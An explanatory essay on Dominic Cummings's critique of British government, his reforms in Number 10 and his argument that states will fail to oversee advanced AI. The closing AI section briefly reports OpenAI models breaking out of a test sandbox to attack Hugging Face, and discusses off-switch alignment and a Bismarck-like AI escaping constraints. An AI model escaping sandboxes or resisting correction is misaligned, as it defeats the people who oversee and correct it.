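# Dominic Cummings's critique of Whitehall and what it implies for AI governance

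## What Cummings says is wrong with Whitehall

Dominic Cummings is a British political strategist. He advised Michael Gove, a Conservative minister, at the Department for Education in the early 2010s, and in 2016 he ran Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. From July 2019 to November 2020 he was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, so he was at the centre of government during the fight over Brexit and most of the first year of Covid. He has since written and lectured often on why British government fails. In October 2026 he spoke about this to a House of Lords committee; The Irish Times, in *Dominic Cummings stuns peers with rant about Britain’s ‘duff’ political system* (2026), described his performance as abrasive.

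### How the centre of government works

"Whitehall" is shorthand for the ministries and central offices of the British government and the officials who staff them. Ministers are politicians, and the prime minister appoints and dismisses them. A secretary of state is the minister in charge of a department, and a permanent secretary is the official who manages it under that minister. Nearly all officials belong to the permanent civil service, which means they stay in post when governments change and ministers cannot freely hire or dismiss them. This arrangement goes back to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, which recommended appointment on merit instead of patronage. The officials outside the permanent civil service are special advisers, and Cummings was one of them. Martin Stanley's *How to Reform the Civil Service* (2026) puts their number at about 120.

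Number 10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury make up the centre. Number 10 is the prime minister's office, and the Treasury controls the money. The Cabinet Office, created during the First World War, coordinates the departments and settles their disputes. The Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior official, has led both the Cabinet Office and the civil service. Orders mostly don't run down from the top. Stanley, a former trade department official, points out that the prime minister cannot instruct cabinet colleagues and that the Cabinet Secretary cannot instruct permanent secretaries, whose first loyalty is to their own minister.

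The criticisms below concern the centre of government as it was organised before July 2026. That month, the government announced a new Office for the PM and Cabinet, to be led by Antonia Romeo, then Cabinet Secretary (Civil Service World, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, 2026).

### The claim of incapacity

Cummings was making his case by 2014, after he had left Gove's office, in a talk on the "hollow men" of Westminster and Whitehall. He drew on his time at the education department. IPPR's *Dominic Cummings on the 'hollow men' of Westminster and Whitehall* describes him as equally frank about the machinery of government and about the personalities and dysfunctions of David Cameron's team. He gave a much fuller version in the Pharos Lecture in Oxford in June 2025, and the edited text is available as *What needs to change about the British government*.

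Cummings argues that the British state cannot reliably make good decisions and carry them out. He attributes this to the people Whitehall appoints, what it rewards them for, and how its offices divide power.

Cummings's argument is about the state's capacity, which is a different complaint from the more familiar one that the state is too big, too poor or too left-wing. A civil service half the size could still move its officials to new jobs every two years, and extra money would pass through the same Treasury process that he thinks wastes the present budget. He says the problem also affected Keir Starmer, then the Labour prime minister, who held meetings where everyone nodded and learned three months later that nobody had done anything. Cummings also counts some officials among his strongest allies for change in 2020. The lecture also discusses immigration, the courts and the war in Ukraine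 at length, but a reader can reject everything it says about them and still accept the argument about capacity.

### The mechanisms

Officials have to change jobs to get a promotion or a pay rise, so Cummings says they move about every two years and nobody stays with a subject long enough to master it. He thinks this career structure destroys expertise, even though the standard defence of a permanent civil service is that it builds expertise.

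Cummings also says that officials are promoted regardless of results. Ministers cannot hire the able outsiders who might displace them, he argues, so officials compete mainly with each other and failure does little harm to their careers. His example is Chris Wormald, whom he holds responsible for the country's pandemic planning and whom Starmer made Cabinet Secretary in December 2024.

Another reason failure has few consequences is that a project seldom has one person responsible for it, so nobody in particular has to push it along or explain why it stalled. During Covid, Cummings's team tried to put one named person in charge of testing, another in charge of vaccines, and so on, so that everyone knew whom to call. He says Whitehall saw this as a revolutionary and hostile act.

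Cummings says ministers can't put things right in meetings because officials write the conclusions before the meeting starts. In his account, discussion changes nothing, and the real contest is over who drafts what the prime minister will say at the end. He claims he did not attend cabinet once in 2020.

Cummings argues that power has moved to the Cabinet Secretary, who has "something like 100 times more power than the average minister". The Cabinet Secretary controls the personnel system, so ambitious officials look to him rather than to the prime minister. He also decides which ministers see what, and is the first person called when a bomb goes off. Cummings says the founders of the Cabinet Office agreed that it must not control personnel or give the prime minister policy advice, but that it gradually came to do both.

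Cummings criticises the Treasury for using a budget cycle shorter than the projects it pays for. He describes a defence project that will run for years but has guaranteed money only until November. Its managers hear that everyone on it will lose their jobs in June, so people leave and the work shuts down. In November the Treasury decides that the project can continue, and the managers hire everybody back, with nothing gained from the interruption.

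Finally, procurement is slow because the rules have piled up. A simple dual carriageway takes years and larger purchases can take 20 or 30 years, so the state keeps buying what it needed when the process began. Cummings accuses the Ministry of Defence of protecting its budget for old tanks while the war in Ukraine depended on drones.

These faults would make one another worse. If a road takes ten years to build and its manager moves on after two, perhaps with a promotion, nobody can see the manager's early mistakes until after they have left.

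### From special educational needs to Chinese cyber operations

In one story from the lecture, an adviser in Number 10 holds a series of meetings with the official in charge of Chinese cyber operations. One day the official is gone and someone new is running the work. When the adviser asks about their previous job, the newcomer says they spent the last two years on special educational needs.

The story mainly illustrates rotation, since the first official's knowledge is lost and the meetings start again with a novice. It also illustrates closed recruitment, because Whitehall filled a highly technical post from among its own generalists, and Number 10's weak control over personnel, because the adviser learns of the change only after it has happened. It doesn't show promotion despite failure, as the newcomer may have been excellent at the previous job. Somebody was in charge of Chinese cyber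 operations throughout, but that person kept changing, so the story doesn't show a failure to name someone responsible.

Cummings gives no date or names, and he introduces the case with "for example", so it may be a composite. He tells a similar story about a Treasury official who worked on science with the security services and was suddenly assigned to cattle at the environment department. He says he persuaded Johnson to write "No!" on the list of appointments, and that this alarmed the Cabinet Secretary. The story is slightly at odds with his claim that prime ministers have no say over officials, since it suggests they have a power they don't use.

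### What other evidence supports

Cummings's complaint about staff rotation has the best independent support. In 1968 Lord Fulton's committee on the civil service complained that "key men rarely stay in one job longer than two or three years", which *Whitehall Monitor 2024* (2024), from the think tank the Institute for Government, quotes to show how old the problem is. Sam Freedman, in *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state*, notes that Fulton also found too few specialists, especially scientists, in key posts, too much reliance on generalists, and no modern project management. Freedman worked alongside Cummings at the education department and is not very fond of his methods, which makes his agreement on this point more persuasive. But a fault that already existed in 1968 cannot by itself explain why government would have got worse since.

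More recent figures confirm that officials change jobs often, though "about every two years" looks like an exaggeration for the senior ranks. The Institute for Government's *Moving on* found in 2019 that managers across Whitehall stayed in post for less than two years and that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office were each losing a quarter of their staff annually. The Senior Salaries Review Body (2026), which advises on top officials' pay, puts the median time that senior officials had spent in their current role at 1.9 years in 2021-22 and 2.7 years in 2024-25. These figures cover only time served so far, and if everybody moved exactly every two years, the median would be about one year. Stanley, who does not defend the practice, speaks of moves every four or five years.

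Turnover has also fallen. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 8.9% of civil servants left the service or changed department in 2024/25, down from 12.7% the year before. A narrower official rate, which seems to count only people leaving the service, was 6.9% in 2025-26, the lowest for five years, according to Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*. The institute is wary of saying the problem is solved, because recruitment freezes have left fewer jobs to move to and nobody publishes figures for moves within a department, which may well have become more common. Since 2022, senior officials in the two lower grades have been expected to stay three years. The Review Body thinks this may have helped, but still judges senior turnover too high.

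Cummings is right that most senior civil service jobs go to insiders, but less right about the rules on hiring outsiders. The Review Body counted 845 new entrants to the senior civil service in 2024-25, of whom about 79% were promoted internally, 11% came from the private sector and 10% came from elsewhere in the public sector. Yet departments must advertise senior posts externally unless a minister or permanent secretary agrees otherwise, and *Senior Civil Servants* (Turley, 2026), a ministerial answer to Parliament, records 90 offers in 2025 for posts advertised only inside government. Outsiders can apply, but existing civil servants took 74% of the posts in externally advertised competitions for higher grades in 2024-25, up from 65%, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service appointments down by 38%*.

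Whitehall's top officials are not quite a closed group. The Institute for Government's *Who runs Whitehall* (2024) found that 68% of them had some outside experience, though only 36% had spent more than three years in a leadership role outside government. Among permanent secretaries the figure was 22%.

The claim that officials are promoted regardless of failure is harder to test, because no one publishes a record of who failed. The sources do show a weak link between results and reward. In a union survey that the Review Body cites, 75% of senior officials saw no clear connection between performance and pay. The government conceded something similar in May 2026, when it tied their pay rises to delivery for the first time, according to the UK government's *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister rewards “the doers not the talkers”*. This does not show that Whitehall promotes people who fail.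 For that, the claim relies on the Wormald case, which rests on Cummings's judgement of one man. Wormald had also run the health department for eight years and education for four before that, so he is a poor example of an official who never stays in one job for long.

Stanley repeats an observer's account in which Johnson asked who was in charge of carrying out a Covid plan and nobody answered. Johnson then turned to Mark Sedwill, the Cabinet Secretary at the time, and said "Is it you?" Sedwill replied that he thought it was the prime minister. Whitehall does have "senior responsible officers" for its projects, but Stanley lists them among the tentative and largely unsuccessful attempts to make officials accountable.

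Cummings's claim that meetings are empty has partial support. Jill Rutter, a former civil servant whom Stanley quotes, calls cabinet committees "pretty useless by and large", with bored ministers reading out notes that junior officials have written for them. She confirms that ministers read from scripts, but not that officials settle the conclusions in advance, a claim that rests mainly on Cummings's word.

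His account of the Cabinet Secretary's power is weaker still, because other informed people describe nearly the reverse. Stanley sees the Cabinet Office as a referee with no organising mind, and the Institute for Government wanted the Cabinet Secretary to have *clearer* authority to lead the civil service. Cummings could answer that control over careers and papers matters more than formal authority. He may be right, but his "100 times" is rhetoric. A prime minister who took over the Cabinet Secretary's powers would gain a great deal if Cummings is right but rather little if Stanley is.

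The Treasury story also comes from Cummings alone, or at least the detail that staff lose their jobs in June and return in November does. Stanley agrees with him that projects are slow, but disagrees about the cause. The design of the Euston terminus for HS2, a high-speed railway, is still in dispute 13 years after the project began. Stanley blames officials and ministers who hurry and start before they have specified what they want, a problem that more speed at the outset would make worse.

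Within six months of the 2024 election, the BBC's *Starmer and Dominic Cummings now agree on one thing* reported that senior figures in the new Labour government were saying in private that Cummings had been right about Whitehall. "The Cummings analysis is where we are in lots of ways," said one. Starmer himself complained of officials comfortable in a "tepid bath of managed decline". The senior figures had strong political reasons to disagree with Cummings, which makes their agreement more credible. But they were anonymous, held similar positions to the one he had held, and had the same motive to blame the civil service for a slow start. They endorsed his general picture but said little about particular mechanisms.

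### The case against

Freedman attributes part of Cummings's frustration to ordinary irritation with necessary checks. Freedman writes that there are good reasons to stop ministers from handing out contracts without any process, and that the rules are if anything too weak. Cummings also cares about waste. He is angry that Whitehall promoted the people responsible for procurement scandals after Covid, and he speaks warmly of a Parliament that jailed offenders during the Napoleonic Wars. He prefers few checks beforehand and severe punishment afterwards. That position is coherent, but punishment does not bring the money back, and it depends on the records that a slow process produces.

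Some checks protect democratic institutions as well as money. In *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, a study of the civil service in constitutional law, Ben Yong (2026) recalls that Johnson and Cummings discussed in 2019 how to get around the Benn Act, which Parliament passed to prevent a no-deal Brexit. Yong has the opposite worry to Cummings, concluding that the service is highly vulnerable to a government bent on weakening democratic institutions because officials' primary duty is to support ministers.

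The most damaging objection concerns politicians. Ministers last about two years in a post, and only one in ten of the junior ministers appointed in 2010 survived to the end of that Parliament, so Freedman thinks a system built for quick results suits them. He includes the department where he and Cummings both worked. None of the policies either of them handled there was properly evaluated, he says, because the department rolled them out nationally without a pilot. It freed academies, the state schools outside local authority control, from the national curriculum, while imposing on primary schools a curriculum detailed enough to require fronted adverbials. Officials didn't cause this contradiction, which arose because one minister believed in autonomy and another didn't.

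Cummings has attacked politicians since the "hollow men" talk, but mostly for letting officials take their power. He has less to say about what ministers do with the power they keep. Ministers set senior officials' pay, for example, which the Institute for Government calculated was still 24% lower in real terms than in 2010. The Review Body heard that, without pay progression, senior officials can raise their salaries only by changing jobs or leaving, which is the zigzag he describes. The UK government's *Government evidence to the Senior Salaries Review Body* (2025) gives a median of £88,500 for a deputy director, the lowest senior grade, against £133,200 for the private-sector equivalent, which partly explains why so few outsiders join. The distinction between an incapable state and an underfunded one is therefore less clear than his argument requires. One of the Labour sources who told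 the BBC that Cummings was right also blamed him and his party for 14 years of low pay, bad leadership and demoralisation.

He also had a chance to act on his own diagnosis. After the 2019 election, Johnson's majority of 80 gave his team the political capital to reform Whitehall, but the Institute for Government found that the team achieved little reform. The Institute accepts the pandemic as a legitimate excuse, but adds that Cummings's adversarial style "made enemies instead of allies".

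Most of the remaining evidence is Cummings's own recollection. He saw things that few people see, some of them secret, and he did not invent the parts of his account that outsiders can check. But he took sides in the disputes he describes, and he chooses which cases to present. Freedman notices that Cummings is also selective in his examples of success, which come from the American military or from single-party states such as China and include no major social reform.

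## His remedies: a control room, data scientists and outside experts in Number 10

Cummings wrote about many of his remedies on his blog before he entered Number 10, where he had sixteen months to try them. He wanted a control room because he thought ministers make decisions using poor information. He wanted data scientists near the prime minister because almost nobody there had technical skills. He wanted outsiders with real authority over particular projects because departments are slow and seldom put one person in charge. These ideas should be considered separately, if only because the control room achieved little while the data team still exists.

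### The seeing room

A seeing room shows decision-makers live data and models of whatever they have to manage. Cummings set out the idea in a 2019 essay, which compares such a room with the ordinary cabinet rooms of summer 1914 and October 1962. He adapted it from Bret Victor, a designer of computer interfaces who had proposed it for workshops. In *Seeing Spaces*, Victor and Hellman (2014) imagined a room where people who build things can see how those things behave over time, and how they might behave instead. Rerun's *Inspired by Bret Victor*, a software company's summary of the talk, explains that the main difficulty with a robot or a drone is now understanding what it is doing and why, rather than putting it together. It adds that people who are serious about understanding what they build make a dedicated room for it, as NASA did with mission control.

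The essay also draws on the physicist Michael Nielsen, who writes about "cognitive technologies", invented ways of representing things that expand what people can think about once they learn them. On his site Cognitive Medium, he gives the example of cubist painting, which shows an object from several viewpoints at once. The equivalent in government would be a briefing paper containing a working model. A minister who doubted an assumption, such as how fast a disease spreads, could change it and see how the forecast changed. That would weaken the officials who draft a meeting's conclusions in advance.

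In January 2020 Cummings reportedly tried to persuade Johnson to leave his small office for a "Nasa-style mission control office" in 12 Downing Street, with senior advisers and live screens around him. The Independent's *How will Dominic Cummings' Nasa-style Whitehall command centre work?* says the plan made no progress at first. That September Cummings and the Number 10 policy unit moved into the Cabinet Office's headquarters at 70 Whitehall, as Civil Service World's *Cummings and No.10 policy unit to move to Cabinet Office* had announced. BBC News' *Civil service shake-up* reports that Johnson hoped the move would give him more influence over departments.

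*Warnings from a whitewashed room as Dominic Cummings launches new mission* (Elliott, Swinford and Kempsell, 2020) describes the control room as a whitewashed room with rows of desks and television screens. Some people at the launch thought it looked more like the sitcom *The Office* than NASA. The screens would eventually track progress on problems such as coronavirus, but at the launch they showed a PowerPoint presentation of government priorities.

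Number 10 could easily buy screens for its control room, but the data to show on them belonged to other people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020), which draws on interviews with 17 contractors, former officials and members of Cummings's team, describes how Johnson wanted detailed NHS performance figures sent straight to Downing Street. Simon Stevens, the head of the NHS, reportedly resisted and asked what use the prime minister would have for them, and Number 10 ended up with a simplified version. Unlike an engineer in Victor's workshop, who owns the robot and can put sensors wherever they like, a prime minister has to ask other people for data, and they may have good reasons to refuse.

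Lloyd warned in 2020, in *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, that much departmental data was of poor quality, full of gaps and locked in old computer systems. Jeni Tennison, of the Open Data Institute, added that every model of a complex system contains assumptions, so outsiders need to be able to take it apart. She thought large simulations of society were "more fantasy than reality" but smaller, focused models were feasible. Cummings would presumably agree about the assumptions, since a seeing room is meant partly to expose them, but a minister can change only those that the modeller has chosen to display.

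### Data scientists beside the prime minister

On 2 January 2020 Cummings published a job advertisement on his blog. Solomons recalls in *Inside the Cummings Revolution* that he wanted unusual economists, unusual data scientists and "super-talented weirdos". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that the advertisement's only tangible result was that two men with unacceptable views were hired and quickly fired.

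The data team had a separate and more successful history. In December 2019 Cummings had already brought in Ben Warner, a data scientist from the Leave campaign, to reorganise how government uses its statistics. Warner wanted to link household records on income, education, health and much else, as New Zealand had done. According to the bureau, the larger plan was for a unit in Number 10 to monitor departments in real time and show the prime minister which ones were underperforming. At present the Treasury has the closest thing to this view, because it sees where the money goes. Cummings said in an Oxford conversation that City Journal published that "information is power" in the Cabinet Office and Treasury, and that a prime minister with better information upsets the existing order.

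He dates the start of the team to January 2020, while 10DS's *10 Data Science* says it formed in the middle of that year. He was recruiting people before the unit had a name, so both dates can be right. Laura Gilbert, a former particle physicist who had helped run a medical technology company, became its first director in September. When she arrived, Number 10 worked from Excel spreadsheets and occasionally from photographs of tables. She told MPs that her team replaced these with about 8,000 live data feeds and interactive policy models (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)). Those tools are much closer to what Cummings asked for in his 2019 essay than anything the reporters saw in 70 Whitehall.

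10DS's contribution to the Covid response is less clear. One of its founders spent most of 2020 leading on Covid analysis, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Ben Henshall*. But *Putting analysis and assessment at the heart of government* (Hodgkin and Kelsey, 2024) gives much of the credit for better pandemic data to the Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office. Before the Taskforce had an analytical team, departments including the Treasury shared analysis selectively to support their own positions. That selective sharing is good evidence for Cummings's view of information as power. The improvement is awkward for his remedy, though, because much of it came from the Cabinet Office, which he wants to close.

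10DS has always been small. Hodgkin and Kelsey count about 25 staff, against roughly 100 in the Joint Data and Analysis Centre, the Cabinet Office team that grew out of the Covid-19 Taskforce. In July 2024, 10DS had 21 full-time equivalent staff, a standing headcount of 25 and a budget of £2.347 million for the year (StreetGuide's *10 Downing Street* (2024)). It builds predictive models and tracks whether departments are delivering the government's priorities, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *10 Downing Street* (2024).

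It has also tried to make data easier to share across Whitehall. Cummings says officials showed his team data projects they were proud of, which had taken two and a half years. By his account, the work itself had taken eight to twelve weeks, and the rest of the time had gone on emails about legal permissions. 10DS later built a free data-sharing system called rAPId. An earlier ministerial answer lists it among the unit's programmes, along with training for officials and year-long placements for AI specialists from industry.

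### What happened to 10DS

In *Snippets 10* (March 2023), Cummings wrote that Johnson had "marginalised" the data science team and that Liz Truss, who became prime minister in September 2022, moved it out of the prime minister's office on her first day. Reports from the time support the claim about Truss. *Rishi Sets About Dismantling Liz's No 10 Reforms* (2022), on the political blog Guido Fawkes, reported that the team left Number 10 under her and that her successor, Rishi Sunak, was not bringing it back. ConservativeHome's *Why Truss's sweeping reorganisation of the Downing Street operation could spell trouble* (2022) appeared two days after she took office, so "first day" is about right. The claim about Johnson is harder to check because official records seldom show a prime minister's lack of interest. The move does not seem to have cut the team off from the prime minister, since Hodgkin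 and Kelsey still described it in April 2024 as close to him and working mainly on decisions that interested him.

Cummings's claim about Starmer is much more doubtful. In Oxford on 19 November 2024, he said that officials had given Starmer a document on his first day to sign off the team's "destruction", and that the Cabinet Office was now dismantling the team and pushing its people out. On the same day, Georgia Gould, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the data science capabilities in the Prime Minister's Office "remain the same" (Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister: Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). In July, in an answer about the "10 Downing Street AI team", she had said that nothing had changed since the election (Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister: Staff* (2024)).

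However, the official answers do not cover whether such a document existed or what anyone told the staff. In the November answer, Gould also confirmed that the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a unit that builds AI tools for public services, was moving to the science department. 10DS had created and managed the incubator, which had about 30 people, more than 10DS itself. If that transfer was what Starmer approved, Cummings was exaggerating a real loss. This is a guess, but it fits both accounts.

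About three months into Starmer's term, Urban wrote in the Institute for Government's *Five ways for Keir Starmer to fix the centre of government* that 10DS "has been moved to the Cabinet Office" and should return to Downing Street. He may have meant the move under Truss. The distinction between the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office is also blurry, because Gould explained in the July answer that the former is, for staffing purposes, a business unit of the latter. A team can therefore belong to both, and ministers and critics can each choose the description that suits them.

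10DS survived. Starmer's chief of staff later arranged for 20 outside "innovation fellows" to join it, as Sylvester reported in The Observer, and in the summer of 2026 the team was advertising for a data scientist to present evidence to the prime minister (10DS's *No10 Data Scientist / Economist*). By June 2025 Cummings was saying only that the Cabinet Office and Treasury had spent five years trying to close it.

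### Outsiders with authority

The Vaccine Taskforce is Cummings's best British example. In March 2020 he and others decided the normal system could not handle vaccines, so they created a separate body led by an outsider, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham. In the interview *Dominic Cummings*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that Johnson freed the taskforce from British and EU procurement rules and Whitehall's usual personnel rules. Britain began giving an approved vaccine that December, before any other Western country.

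In this model, authority depends on the prime minister. Cummings concedes that parts of Whitehall still obstructed the taskforce, and that such a body succeeds only if its leader pushes hard and the prime minister visibly backs them. In a simpler example from the same month, he says officials reported that protective equipment for the NHS would not arrive from China until the summer, because they always sent it by sea. Demand would peak within weeks, so Number 10 had the airlines send planes for the equipment. Only Johnson could order people to ignore the rules and accept the legal responsibility himself.

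Cummings complains that Whitehall closed the taskforce afterwards instead of copying it, and that officials learned to stay slow from the legal actions over its shortcuts. The taskforce had advantages that most policies lack, such as a single goal and an emergency that ended most arguments about cost. An outside leader is evidently not enough, since NHS Test and Trace had the same emergency and a leader from business, Dido Harding, but did much worse. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that the service's call centres failed to reach 20% of cases over the summer of 2020. In October the service temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because of how it used Excel.

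The other example comes from the Pentagon. In *On the referendum #31*, Cummings (2019) quotes at length a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article about Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch, and analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people and typing the totals into spreadsheets. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, set up a team of six to automate this. In normal defence procurement, one organisation writes the requirements, another develops the technology and another puts it into service, each waiting for the last to finish. Maven's team did these things in parallel. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software, and the analysts who would use it kept testing versions and reporting problems. The first algorithms reached analysts working against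 the Islamic State group in early December, just over six months after the project started.

Cummings concludes that the Pentagon's main obstacle was its own bureaucracy, not the technology. That seems fair, though the article appeared too early to show how well the software lasted. Two details fit his wider programme less well. The six founders were not experts in AI or even in computer science, and their first job was to find people who were. Maven also began inside a department, on the order of its second most senior leader, so it supports using small teams with powerful backers but does little to justify moving power to the head of government.

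### Closing the Cabinet Office

The second half of the Pharos Lecture turns these experiments into a plan. Cummings wants a new prime minister to replace many senior officials on the first day, close the Cabinet Office and take over its functions. The prime minister would control senior appointments, and ministers could hire from outside. The prime minister's office would design a new process for long-term budgets, which would end much of the Treasury's power. Science and technology would take up the prime minister's time as national security and budgets do now. He insists that the parts depend on each other, because new people will fail in the old institutions and existing officials will fail if they are asked to reform themselves.

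Some of these changes need less upheaval than Cummings suggests. He has claimed that prime ministers have no say over officials, but he told Patel that the prime minister can order the removal of any senior official from a post, with some legal complications. A defence secretary, he said, can dismiss only three personal advisers. If he is right, a determined prime minister could start making some of the changes immediately.

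He is not alone in wanting a stronger centre. Urban also proposes merging the core of the Cabinet Office with Number 10, and the government announced something similar in July 2026. Urban would move the management of the civil service to a separate body and give the prime minister a proper economic unit, without replicating the Treasury. Tony Blair told the institute that he would now want "a completely different skillset at the centre of government". The main disagreement is over whether career officials should keep their protection from politicians.

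### Objections and replies

Freedman (2022) argues in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong* that Cummings's examples of success are unlike social reform. The Manhattan Project and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were long, technical and largely secret, and politicians had little to do except fund them. Reforming schools or welfare means persuading millions of people and living with their reactions. Cummings can point to the Vaccine Taskforce, which worked in a democracy and in public view. But it was also a technical project with a clear end point, so it answers the objection about democracy better than the objection about social reform.

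Freedman also thinks Cummings relies on brilliant people working without any restrictions. At the education department, Cummings wanted to free academies from nearly all regulation and judge them by exam results. One school leader replied that if there were enough head teachers of the calibre this required, "we wouldn't need reforms". Freedman argues that new institutions face the same shortage, because the few experts in any field end up joining them and bring their old beliefs.

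Cummings would probably answer that Whitehall has never properly tried to recruit such people. Gilbert's experience partly supports this. She hired engineers by setting them a four-hour coding problem, after senior colleagues had told her that each technologist would need "at least two Whitehall sherpas" to translate for them. Yet Sylvester reports that only 10 of the 1,500 officials who entered a Number 10 competition for AI ideas passed its maths test. That supports what Cummings says about skills in the civil service, but also what Freedman says about the shortage of skilled people. Gilbert suggests recruiting technologists for two-year tours of duty, which might well work but would bring back the turnover that Cummings complains about.

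Running departments from Number 10 is also difficult in practice. Tennison noticed that the 2020 advertisement sought nobody with experience of changing a large organisation, as though the centre could have good ideas and impose them by force of personality. Lloyd expected "challenge" from 10DS to make departments defensive, and Gilbert did meet resistance from people who felt that outsiders were invading their work. Cummings describes the prime minister's attention as the scarcest resource in government, so it is odd to have the prime minister also handle budgets, appointments and technology. He would reply that named leaders with delegated authority reduce the prime minister's workload. They do, but each needs the prime minister's visible support when a department resists, and a prime minister can give that to only a few projects at a time.

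Cummings's remedies would give more power to prime ministers, but he portrays recent ones as distracted or incompetent. He says Johnson wanted to spend 2020 making friends with journalists. Freedman argues that Cummings made Johnson more reckless by encouraging him to suspend Parliament and expel Conservative MPs who disagreed. Freedman thinks institutional rules matter more than brilliant people because they stop bad leaders from wrecking the system. Cummings's own account of 10DS also weakens his case, because he says Johnson and Truss both damaged the team, and greater control over Number 10 would have made that easier.

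He replies that voters can remove a prime minister but not a Cabinet Secretary, so power should lie with the person they can dismiss. He says that making ministerial responsibility genuine again "is not fascism". This is a serious argument, but a bad leader can do harm before the next election. It also assumes that better leaders would come forward if the job carried real power, and he has offered little evidence for that.

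The same trade-off applies to contracts and appointments. Freedman believes Cummings acted in good faith when he overrode procurement rules to get protective equipment, but says the rules exist for people who don't. Cummings can answer that delay also leads to deaths, and in the spring of 2020 he was probably right. His argument is weaker for a permanent change, since Johnson waived the rules for particular tasks in an emergency. The two men hired and fired after the January advertisement show what can go wrong when an adviser recruits through his blog. 10DS now recruits by open competition under the ordinary civil service rules, and candidates sit a technical test before their interview. This keeps Cummings's emphasis on proven skill without letting ministers choose whom they like.

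## Why he thinks governments will fail to oversee advanced AI

Cummings was worrying about AI before he entered Number 10. *On the referendum #31*, the March 2019 essay that discusses Project Maven, ends with several pages on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He returned to the subject in a long post of March 2023, in the Oxford conversation of November 2024, and in *AI and power* (2026), a post of 30 October 2026. His argument is scattered across these pieces, but put in order it runs roughly as follows:

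1. Advanced AI could be catastrophic, it is developing fast, and people may get only one chance to make it safe.
2. Governments have failed at easier problems, such as regulating research that makes pathogens more dangerous.
3. Most of the people who can build or judge advanced AI work for companies.
4. Recent shocks, including Covid and the war in Ukraine, did not make the state reform itself.

Cummings concludes that people should expect governments to fail by default, and that ordinary safety regulation will block useful work while missing the real dangers. Readers who think AI is no riskier than earlier software could accept everything he says about the state without being very alarmed, because ordinary incompetence is intolerable only if governments may not get a second attempt.

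### One attempt

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The 2019 essay illustrates it with an off switch, an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long worked on the problem. The designers want a system that lets people press the switch, doesn't disable it, doesn't press it unasked, and keeps the switch when it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky says that when people build something smarter than themselves, "you have to get it right on the first try".

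Cummings also thinks closed, centralised security has worked badly for nuclear weapons, where false alarms have nearly started wars, and he assumes that spies would steal any breakthrough from an AI company almost at once. Open systems become safer because outsiders find the faults, but that takes trial and error, which AGI may not allow. "Are we snookered?!" he asks, and he has no answer. His own remedies have the same problem, because they also rely on trial and error. Maven's team kept testing versions until one worked, which is safe only when failures do little harm.

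In 2019 he was undecided about when human-level AI would arrive. He cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had given even odds of it by 2028, but also two physicists who would rather bet on 50 to 80 years. He recalled that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Because even the best researchers can't tell what is coming, Cummings wanted more resources for safety. The shorter estimates have held up much better. His October 2026 post begins with the night that month when OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, including some of the most important open problems in the field.

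The claim about a single attempt is more doubtful, at least for present systems. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computer environment, during cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) treats this as a failure that better controls might have prevented, so developers can still learn from their mistakes. But it also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, the non-profit that assessed the attack. She felt it was more than halfway to an AI takeover and was not sure that such a clear warning would come again in time. Governments have some time to learn until a system can stop people from correcting it.

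### Bismarck as a superintelligence

The March 2023 post retells the career of Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, as the story of a superintelligence. In 1862 the king of Prussia is losing a constitutional struggle with the liberals. An ally persuades him to give power to Bismarck, who seems to share the king's goals. Educated observers believe Bismarck is shallow and that constitutional limits will restrain him. In Cummings's telling, the king's side has one chance to make sure Bismarck is aligned and misses it.

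Bismarck defeats the liberals, but his main goal is to increase his own power and freedom of manoeuvre. He writes a new constitution that gives him a uniquely powerful post, and he turns hostile intelligence services against their own side. Everybody knows he lies, yet they keep making deals with him because opposing him is more dangerous. Plotters eventually remove him when he is old. His successors inherit a system of alliances that they don't understand, and it collapses into the First World War. Cummings concludes that safeguards made for normal people fail against extreme ability combined with few scruples. He expects AI trained on the internet to come closer and closer to matching Bismarck's skills.

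When Cummings explained his comparison of Bismarck to advanced AI in a 2023 interview, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that switching Bismarck off "kind of works at the end". "Well, it's human, so it gets really old," Cummings replied. Age was the one safeguard Bismarck could not defeat, and software doesn't age, so the comparison understates the danger in this respect. It overstates the danger in other ways, because engineers can train an AI system and test it in thousands of trial situations before deploying it, however imperfectly, and nobody could do either with Bismarck before he took office.

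Cummings also chose Bismarck, who is famous because he escaped his constraints, so the example doesn't show how often constraints hold. In the same interview, Cummings said it was hard to imagine a Bismarck emerging in Britain or America, because the system would crush him. He thinks the features that protect these countries from a Stalin also make them chronically incompetent. That view is reasonable, but it implies that constitutional limits can restrain very able people, even if they also make government less competent. The comparison is more convincing about how a very able agent gains power, which is by one side in a quarrel inviting it in to help them win.

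### Do easy failures predict hard ones?

Cummings says governments regulated gain-of-function research disastrously before Covid and did no better afterwards. He means research that alters a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily or does more harm, usually to learn how to prepare for it. Yet in a conversation published by City Journal, he called this research "almost trivially simple" compared with AI. Experts can weigh its benefits against its risks and decide on rules, whereas the people building AI systems disagree completely about what the risks are.

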